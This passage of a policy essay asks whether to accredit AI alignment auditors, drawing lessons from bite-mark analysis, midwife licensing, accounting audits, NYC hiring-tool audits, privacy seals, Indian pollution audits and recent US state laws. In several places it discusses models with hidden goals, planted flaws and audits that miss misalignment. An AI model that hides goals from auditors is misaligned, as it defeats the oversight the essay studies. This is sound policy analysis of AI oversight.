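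Sauerwein and colleagues reviewed the whole field of bite-mark analysis for the standards agency NIST, considering more than 400 sources, and concluded that it lacks a sufficient scientific foundation. Researchers haven't shown that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records it accurately or that examiners can interpret the result. NIST (2023) finalised the review with only minor changes. Sauerwein and colleagues trace calls for better evidence back to 1960, when a British dentist, Ron Fearnhead, matched bites in food to the teeth that had made them and then found an unrelated set of teeth that fitted just as well.

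Bite-mark analysis stayed in use despite more than 60 years of warnings, partly because certification lent authority to individual witnesses. At the Wisconsin trial of Robert Lee Stinson, a board-certified examiner testified that there was "no margin for error" in the identification. Stinson spent 23 years in prison before DNA testing cleared him.

Judges also looked to the board for scientific approval. American courts often ask whether the relevant experts generally accept a technique. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, observes that appeals courts have treated the ABFO as the authority on that question, although forensic dentists run it and many of them do this work for a living. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered the case of a man named Hill, whose trial had included a claimed match that the board's newer guidelines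 wouldn't permit. The court cited those guidelines at length but let the conviction stand, reasoning that if it ruled for Hill, "most convictions involving forensic evidence would never be final". Even the dissenting opinion treated the board as the relevant scientific community.

Judging practitioners one by one can also shield their method from scrutiny. In a 2005 Michigan case, a federal court rejected a dentist's bite-mark testimony as unreliable and blamed the dentist, whose evidence had already been discredited in other cases. Saks and colleagues argue that the testimony had largely followed the field's normal practice. An accreditor of alignment auditors could make the same mistake by expelling a firm for missing a flaw that every other firm would also have missed. The expulsion would look like strict oversight, and nobody would re-examine the tools.

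The courts share the blame with the board. *Marx* came before the board existed, and Saks and colleagues attribute the method's survival mainly to judges who admitted the evidence because earlier judges had. The board has also tightened its rules. Since 2018 an examiner may conclude only that a suspect is excluded, that a suspect is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Draft (2025), in *The Evolution of Bite Mark Analysis and the Role of the ABFO*, credits the board with a serious effort to clarify the technique's limits. Practitioners made the same defence in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, which is on the American Academy of Forensic Sciences website but isn't the academy's official position. They said that the misidentifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s and that critics were judging today's examiners by abandoned standards.

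This argument has some merit. Morgan counts at least 27 wrongful convictions involving bite-mark errors, and in the most recent of the original trials, in 2006, the examiner had no certificate and ignored the board's standards. But the reform came more than 40 years after *Marx*, and only after DNA tests had exposed the errors. Morgan also argues that the evidence doesn't support using bite marks even to rule people out. As of mid-2024, Texas was the only state that kept bite-mark comparisons out of its courts.

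*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Research Council report, found no scientific studies to support dentists' confidence that they could identify who left a bite mark. It still recommended making laboratory accreditation and individual certification mandatory across forensic science. It also recommended research into accuracy and an independent federal agency to oversee the field, but Congress never created the agency.

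Supporters of accrediting alignment auditors now can fairly cite this as a precedent, since the council thought practitioners should be supervised even before their methods were proven. But it wanted certification and validation together, and PCAST later insisted that certification can't substitute for validation. Certification is cheaper and quicker than validation. Bite-mark examiners were first certified in the 1970s, but their methods were never validated.

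### What a licence did for mothers

The best evidence that an early credential can help comes from midwifery. Before the First World War, midwives, many without formal training, attended about 40% of American births. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Because the states acted at different times, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, could compare the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a licensing law with the change over the same years in states that didn't.

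Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Maternal deaths in the data averaged 648 per 100,000 births, and the laws prevented roughly 44 of those. Since midwives attended only a minority of births, deaths among their own patients must have fallen by more, about 18% if the laws left the midwives' share of births unchanged.

States that passed these laws might have been improving public health in other ways at the same time, so Anderson and colleagues checked for this. They found no evidence that maternal deaths had started to fall before the laws took effect. They also looked at deaths that a midwife couldn't have prevented. If the real cause had been antiseptic habits spreading, for instance, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but the laws made no detectable difference to either. These checks can't rule out every other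 explanation, but very few studies of licensing come this close to isolating its effect.

Midwifery laws reduced deaths even when their standards were low. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they called a doctor to difficult births. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and these laws cut deaths by about 5%. States that required a diploma from a school of midwifery may have reduced deaths more, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

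Such a low bar worked because the people who set it knew practices that saved lives. Puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants carried on their hands and clothes, caused about half of all maternal deaths at the start of the century. Instructors taught midwives to wash, avoid using forceps and recognise when they needed a doctor. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8% after licensing, and deaths from other complications fell nearly as much.

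Anyone who cites midwives in favour of accrediting alignment auditors therefore has to name the auditors' equivalent of hand-washing. One candidate is having a person read the worst-scoring transcripts, although the evidence for it comes from an audit of five models. Others are correct statistics and freedom from conflicts of interest. Nobody has yet found a simple precaution that makes an auditor much more likely to discover a hidden goal.

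By 1900 most states licensed doctors, who led the campaign to blame midwives for puerperal fever. Yet studies from the period found that more mothers died in the care of doctors than in the care of trained midwives. Doctors routinely used forceps and anaesthetics, and they came to births after treating infectious patients. Some of the gap may be due to midwives calling doctors to difficult births. Even so, doctors seem to have been more dangerous than trained midwives despite holding the more prestigious licence, and licensing did little to change their habits.

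Licensing also tends to achieve less where regulation is already heavy. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the rest. The study also found some evidence that strict rules raised the price of basic dental work. Anderson and colleagues suggest that introducing a first requirement may have a very different effect from tightening an existing one. Almost nobody regulates alignment auditors yet, so the midwives are the closer comparison. A modest first standard might therefore bring most of the benefit, while a more demanding one might mainly raise the price of audits.

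### Accountants without accounting principles

New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896. The law reserved the title for people who passed a state exam and some established accountants whom the state excused from it, but anyone could still audit a company's books. The examiners had no official accounting principles to test. The American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body, adopted the first few in 1934, after the stock market crash and long discussions with the New York Stock Exchange.

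For nearly four decades, American states certified accountants who had no agreed rules for much of what they did. Certification didn't prevent the rules from emerging, and it may have helped by giving the profession members, exams and a reputation to protect. It also meant that a recognised profession already existed when Congress decided in 1933 that companies selling shares to the public needed independent auditors. Supporters of early accreditation can reasonably hope for something similar in AI.

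Certification didn't ensure that auditors checked whether a company's assets existed. In December 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Price Waterhouse, one of the most respected firms in the country, had audited the company for years. Its staff had examined documents that described goods in warehouses and debts from customers, but they hadn't visited the warehouses or written to the customers, which the profession didn't require. In 1940 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, found that the auditors had largely followed the procedures then thought mandatory, but it attributed their failure to the way they had carried out the work.

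Forty-two years after the first certificates, the standard audit still didn't include a look at the stock. This is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it first appears, because the practice changed quickly after the scandal. Within a year, the institute had told its members to observe the counting of stock and to confirm debts with customers wherever they reasonably could. It could do this because it already had the membership and standing to set rules for auditors across the country. Without such a body, each firm would have decided for itself what to change.

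The institute was also under pressure from the SEC, which was holding hearings and could write audit rules itself if the profession didn't. Nobody could explain the failure away, because anyone could go to a warehouse and see that the drugs weren't there.

### Who could see a failure, and who could act on it

These cases differ more in whether people outside the profession could see the credential failing and get it changed than in how early it was introduced.

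| Practitioners | Could outsiders see failures? | Could outsiders force a change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Often, because faulty programs crash | Buyers could go elsewhere, and regulators could reject some products | Methods changed with hardly any licensing |
| Bite-mark examiners | Rarely, before DNA testing | Courts could, but they deferred to precedent and to the certifying board | The method outlasted decades of warnings |
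| Midwives | Yes, in the count of maternal deaths | Yes, because officials controlled their licences | Deaths fell |
| Doctors at births | Yes, in the same count | Hardly, because doctors had great influence over their own licensing | Dangerous habits persisted |
| Accountants | Sometimes, when assets turned out to be missing | Yes, once the SEC existed | Audits changed within a year of a scandal |

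Evidence that a practice was failing wasn't enough to change it. Anyone could see the count of maternal deaths, but only midwives had to answer to people outside their own profession. Courts had the power to exclude bite-mark evidence, but most didn't use it even after DNA tests had freed innocent people. Saks and colleagues mention two other forensic techniques that were abandoned faster, voice identification and the matching of bullets by their lead. The FBI stopped offering its voice identification experts as prosecution witnesses after a critical review by the National Academy of Sciences. Bite-mark work had no comparably powerful user to act on criticism, only dentists and prosecutors scattered across the country.

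A credential can make it easier or harder for outsiders to correct practitioners, depending on who controls it. Health officials can correct a practitioner whose licence they have the power to withdraw, but practitioners who certify one another can answer critics by pointing to their certificates. This favours a credentialing body whose members mostly come from outside the trade, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. But outside control can be abused too. Many of the doctors who pressed for the regulation of midwives wanted to abolish midwifery altogether, and AI developers would have just as much of a conflict of interest if they gained control of the auditors' credential.

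Five groups of practitioners are too few to prove a general rule, particularly when the question used to sort them was chosen after the outcomes were known. If a question had no bearing on how credentials turn out, and each group had a 50% chance of fitting it, the chance that all five would fit is about 3%. But somebody who tried 20 such questions would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that all five fit. The cases aren't a random sample either. Bite-mark analysis is famous because it sent innocent people to prison, and there must be many credentials that did neither good nor harm and that nobody has written about. Only the study of midwives had a proper comparison group.

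A single case can still disprove a universal claim. The events of 1939 show that an early credential doesn't always prevent a practice from changing, and bite-mark analysis shows that certification doesn't always lead to validation. Beyond that, the cases suggest what to look for, but we can't use them to estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Where alignment auditing falls

Alignment auditing is uncomfortably similar to bite-mark analysis when it tries to determine whether a model has hidden goals. Both rely heavily on judgement, and outsiders may never learn of a mistake. Outsiders may notice when a model breaks into another organisation's computers, as creditors notice missing money, but they have little power to act because the developer controls the model and the logs.

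Alignment auditors have some advantages over bite-mark examiners. Researchers can plant flaws in a model whenever they like, whereas an ethics committee would be unlikely to let anyone bite volunteers hard enough to imitate an assault. Planted flaws may still make the job look easier than it is, as may the pigskin and cadavers used to study bite marks. Alignment researchers are also unusually open about their field's failures. Much of the evidence against current audit tools comes from the people who build them, while bite-mark examiners in 1980 did not make a habit of reporting evidence against their own methods.

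That openness may not last once a credential is worth money. Mary Bush, a dentist at the University at Buffalo, studied bite marks on cadavers and found that skin distorted the marks unpredictably. According to Morgan, forensic dentists praised her research until defence lawyers began to cite it in court. Then, she says, they bullied her. An accreditor should therefore pay for critical research and give the researchers a say in the rules from the start, before certified auditors have contracts to lose.

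The DNA exonerations suggest a second precaution, which is to preserve the evidence. Scientists could apply a test that hadn't existed at the time of the trial because police and laboratories had kept blood, saliva and clothing for years. A better way to find hidden goals may also arrive years after an audit, but auditors can use it only if the model still exists. An accreditor could require auditors to keep their transcripts and notes, and could refuse to recognise an audit unless the developer stores the exact version of the model that the auditors examined. Each year, it could have another team repeat a few old audits with the newest tools. This would not require agreement about which of today's methods work.

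## Whether accredited audits mislead those who rely on them

Repeating old audits with better tools would show which were wrong, but by then insurers, regulators and customers may have relied on them for years. Critics of early accreditation worry about checkbox auditing, in which the auditor confirms that a company took the required steps without finding out whether the risk is under control. They also worry about false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system's safety than the audit supports. Either can occur without the other, since everybody may know that a checkbox audit is worthless, and readers of an excellent audit may think it covered more than it did.

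Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of both problems in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't easily judge whether a hospital treated its patients well, so they checked whether it had a system for monitoring quality. Some organisations set up an office to satisfy the auditors and otherwise carried on as before, while others reshaped their work around whatever auditors could check. Power argued that audits reassured the public in either case, and that after scandals people demanded more audits instead of asking whether audits worked. His thesis is hard to test, because the public's trust in auditors may be deserved, but researchers have since measured how a few audit and certification schemes performed.

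### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. Employers must have the tools audited for bias every year and publish a summary. Auditors must report the impact ratio between groups, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

Many of these tools score applicants, and for those, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers rarely choose people that way. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, men have a 16% chance of an interview and women have a 4% chance. The ratio that matters to applicants is then 0.25, and the rules don't require the auditor to report it.

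In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can make the reported ratios of selection rates misleading. For example, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 500 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 500 were all women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and about 1.27 if it selected them all.

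American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants could all have belonged to a single group, and 28% if they resembled the other applicants in race and sex.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to make any tool look fair. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

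About half of these audits contained at least one unfavorable result, a ratio below 0.8, but descriptions of the audits were often more reassuring than the results. One software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

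For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the use of an automated tool. Nobody outside the companies can know whether the employers without reports were breaking the law. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance" because a missing audit isn't evidence of a violation.

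An employer could also keep an unfavourable audit private, since a low ratio might invite a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues suggest this freedom may help explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. A job seeker who reads the published audits may therefore see an unusually favourable sample.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

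Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, reports that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency responsible has since become more aggressive in general.

A misleading credential can't have caused these failures, because the law requires auditors to be independent but not accredited. The prescribed metric contributed to them, as did employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The rules fixed the formula but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, left auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and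 how to interpret it.

A good accreditor could have expelled auditors who used random numbers or awarded meaningless passes, but it couldn't have changed the median rule or made a reluctant employer commission an audit.

### One certificate for any amount of effort

A bias audit at least gives readers some numbers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows only that a company met the requirements, so readers can't see the large gap in effort that one auditor complained about. One company might fill in a two-page form on its model's possible harms while another spends six months studying them, and both could truthfully say they assess impacts.

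Other practitioners told Groves and colleagues that the standard is so general that two certifiers in the same industry could interpret it differently. They also doubted that better procedures reliably produce safer systems, especially when a company can satisfy the requirements superficially.

Suppose a company can meet the standard thoroughly for $500,000 or superficially for $20,000. A company that wants only the certificate will spend $20,000, and one that wants to understand its risks will spend $500,000 whether or not anyone certifies it. A customer who sees the two certificates can't tell which company is which. The standard is mainly at fault, because stricter accreditation of the certifiers might make their decisions more consistent but couldn't make them require more than the standard does.

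Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it was not designed to show that a model is safe. A company that meets the standard should at least have someone in charge of AI risk and records for an outside auditor to examine, and both would help an alignment auditor. The complaints are also practitioners' opinions, and there seems to be no study of whether certified companies have fewer AI incidents than uncertified ones.

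### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

A credential can also do harm by attracting the wrong applicants. In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, using data on about half a million popular sites from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

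| | Sites with the seal | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. It also remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, which have more ways to fail the tests.

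A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. This is adverse selection, which Akerlof described in the market for used cars. A site with bad practices may need a seal to attract customers more than a well-known shop does, and TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants told it about themselves.

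The seal seems to have been more reliable at first. Of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998, none was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. The untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% of about 1,500 sites by January 2000 and 3.4% of a similar number by January 2006. Respectable founding members gave the seal a reputation that could benefit worse sites for years, because users were slow to learn that the seal had changed.

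TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both this and Edelman's finding could be true. Suppose all of the 12% were untrustworthy, along with 5.4% of the applicants TRUSTe accepted. Then about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe kept out more than 70% of those. The group it accepted would still have been less trustworthy than the web as a whole.

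A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. For instance, the rules didn't limit how much email a site could send, and giving an address to one certified site brought 485 messages a week. Ordinary users probably took the seal as a sign of a decent business, so by Edelman's measure the seal misled them even when TRUSTe applied its own rules correctly.

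TRUSTe's standard was too narrow, and its incentives made the problem worse. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. It reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Since January 2003 it had received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a result at least that good would have happened about 7% of the time even if its seal had meant nothing. BBBOnLine was also slow, had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed its privacy programme to new ones. An accreditor of alignment auditors that examined firms thoroughly could have the same problems.

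This kind of adverse selection depends on applicants being free to choose whether to apply. Illinois requires an audit from every major frontier developer, so the worst ones can't use the audit itself to stand out. A voluntary badge for audited developers or a voluntary credential for auditors would be much more vulnerable to it.

### The same auditors under different incentives

The best evidence on what a credential can and can't do comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. The pollution regulator certified the auditors under rules that were strict on paper. Between them, the four members of each team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15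 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

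The researchers and the regulator then tried a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them into a new system for two years. In that system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
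- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The repeat visits, or back-checks, also let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants. Late in the second year, they had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system as well. Auditors under that system tended to report dust levels just inside the legal limit.

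| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, but 59% were above it in the back-checks. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, though the remaining gap in the table shows that some continued.

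Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and could now identify them. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and still found that auditors reported more violations under the new one. Each firm held the same certificate under both, so the certificate can't explain why it was more honest in the new system.

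The certificate may still have been useful. The regulator's power to withdraw it meant little while nobody checked the readings, but back-checks may have made withdrawal a real threat. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, because the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay. The evidence suggests that a demanding credential did little to keep auditors honest when the companies they audited could choose and pay them and nobody checked the results.

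Several current AI proposals repeat Gujarat's original arrangement. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the laws and bills on independent verification organisations, developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose is much closer to Gujarat's new system, since it would assign auditors itself.

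But better incentives would probably achieve less in alignment auditing than they did in Gujarat. The pollution auditors there had instruments that worked, so they could report accurately if they wanted to. Suppose an alignment auditor's tools find 30% of real flaws, and the auditor leaves half of those out of its report to please the client. Perfect incentives would double the share of flaws reported, from 15% to 30%, but the other 70% would remain undetected.

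Alignment audits are also harder to back-check than dust readings, because a second audit has the same blind spots as the first, while a second dust reading is a fairly reliable check. The nearest equivalent would be to give auditors a model with a planted flaw, without telling them it is a test.

The Gujarat case also complicates the worry that audits give false assurance. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the old audits were unreliable, and officials hardly looked at them. Few insiders were deceived, yet the audits had gone on for 13 years when the experiment began, which fits Power's account of auditing as a ritual.

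### Relying on the company's word

People who want accreditation can reasonably reply that refusing to create a credential doesn't make the public sceptical. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey report by Lydia Preston in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. Accrediting alignment auditors can't have caused that belief, because no accreditor existed. People may assume that AI is regulated like medicines or electrical goods.

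The survey also supports the critics, because someone who already thinks that certificates are compulsory may take news of "accredited auditors" as confirmation. The survey covered AI tools in general, and that one figure doesn't show how much people rely on the certificates they imagine. Still, it weakens the idea that everyone will stay appropriately cautious as long as the authorities don't accredit auditors.

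Without auditors, people have to rely on what companies say about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) observes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. An audit with known weaknesses may be better evidence than a developer's press release, even if readers trust both too much.

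Whether a weak audit leaves people better off depends on how they respond to it. In the earlier example of an audit that catches 30% of natural flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 8%. Suppose a hospital group would have let the unaudited model into one of its computer systems, but the clean result persuades it to let the model into two. If a misaligned model would do the same damage in each system, the expected damage rises by 60%. The group is better off only if it increases the model's access by less than a quarter. With an audit that catches 85% of flaws, it could increase access more than fivefold before the expected damage returned to its original level.

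False assurance is most dangerous when the audit is weak and the reader will base a large decision on it. A hospital with doubts about a model that would have used it anyway loses nothing by reading an audit report that finds no problems.

### Whether people read the limits

A clear scope label like Hallam Audit's ought to keep readers from concluding too much. No one seems to have published a test of such a label for an AI audit, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

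TRUSTe's terms and conditions forbade users to rely on its certifications. Hundreds of sites still paid for the seal, presumably because visitors relied on it anyway, and one site credited the seal with an increase in registrations. Limits stated only in a legal document are unlikely to help anyone who sees a logo on a page.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An accreditor that lets auditors assess their own business partners, as long as the report discloses the relationship, could therefore make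 audits more misleading.

Short explanations have worked better. In a 2011 trial with a national sample of American adults, the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that 39% thought the Food and Drug Administration approved only "extremely effective" drugs. Participants chose between a drug shown only to lower cholesterol and one shown to prevent heart attacks. A brief explanation of what approval did and didn't establish raised the share who chose the better-supported drug from about 59% to about 71%. That is a useful gain, though more than a quarter of those who read it still chose the other drug.

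The readers in that trial had the explanation in front of them when they chose, but most people will hear about an alignment audit from a news report or the developer. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news stories wrongly said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". A scope label is more likely to help the insurers and regulators who read the report itself.

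Before issuing any credentials, an accreditor could test whether audit statements mislead the people who rely on them. It could show one group of insurance underwriters Hallam Audit's full statement and another group the same statement without its exclusions, then ask both how likely the audited model is to have a hidden goal and how much cover they would offer. If the two groups gave the same answers, the accreditor would know that listing the exclusions didn't affect how underwriters used the audit.

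## What legal weight an accredited audit would carry

An underwriter who doubts an audit can ignore it, but a judge may not be able to, because a statute can set in advance how much legal weight the audit carries. Developers, auditors and regulators all want legally defensible audits, but they need to defend different things.

If a model hurts someone, many of the resulting lawsuits would allege that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, so the jury would judge how the developer behaved. A developer that paid for the best available audit may have taken reasonable care even if the audit had little chance of finding the flaw. Accreditation helps this defence because the developer can say it relied on a firm that the authorities considered competent.

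The audit's error rates matter more if the developer also argues that a clean result shows the model had no hidden goal. In the earlier example of an audit with 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an aligned model is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one (0.9 / 0.7). With 85% sensitivity and the same specificity, it is six times as likely (0.9 / 0.15).

In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court ruled that generally only the client can sue an accountant for a negligent audit, though people the accountant meant to influence can sue over careless false statements. That case concerned investors' money, and courts may be more willing to allow suits over physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she said she had slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal.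 A patient harmed by a certified medical chatbot might try the same argument against its auditor.

American courts overturn federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they expect an agency to explain how the evidence led to its decision. Without error rates for auditing methods, an agency would struggle to explain why it approved one firm's methods and rejected another's. It could more easily defend a choice based on degrees, certificates and published standards, so officials who fear lawsuits will tend to favour applicants who meet those criteria.

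### What the state laws require

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, though the governor's order brought publication forward to May 2027. According to the signed text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether they can assess risks, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. The agency doesn't have to ask for evidence that their methods work, but it could, because the statute lists only the minimum it must consider.

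The law doesn't require any company to hire a verification organisation, and nobody is liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit could help either side. For example, a plaintiff could point to warnings in it that the developer had ignored.

An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model at the time of the injury, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. Legislators removed this presumption before passing the bill. LawAI describes a liability shield of this kind but incorrectly says the bill failed.

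The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even with the milder wording. In its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the alliance objected that it was unclear who would "identify" a standard or when it would apply, and predicted that companies would buy audits defensively. It also objected that applicants didn't have to show that anyone had independently validated their methods. The alliance would prefer companies to assess themselves, but the signed text resolves neither the uncertainty about standards nor the lack of validation.

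AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, requires auditors to register before selling compliance audits from January 2029. They must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their procedures, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law sets no standard for that basis, and auditors who make no such claims don't have to describe anything. A firm that publishes a mediocre detection rate may therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing.

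Registered auditors must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. No such standard exists for finding hidden goals, so an auditor required to look for them would be fairly free to choose a method. Once the industry widely recognised a standard method, the same rule could require auditors to use it.

Illinois requires audits but leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party each year. The auditor reports on whether the developer followed the law's rules on frontier AI frameworks, which are written plans for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions no system for approving auditors or validating their methods. An auditor would probably need to examine a developer's alignment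 tests only if the developer had committed to such tests in its framework.

The Illinois law doesn't give injured people a right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case might still try to use a published audit as evidence.

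| Law or bill | Who decides which auditors qualify | Timetable | What it requires of their methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria by January 2028 | Applicants describe them |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | From January 2029 | Auditors explain any claims that they are valid |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires an independent third party | Yearly from January 2028 | Nothing in the official summary |
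| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | An under secretary of commerce | Licensing rules within 180 days of enactment | They must be "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk |

Connecticut's pilot offers companies more than California's laws do. Certification by an organisation approved by the state's consumer-protection department would help a company in court but would not fully shield it, according to LawAI. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system, and legislators there may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

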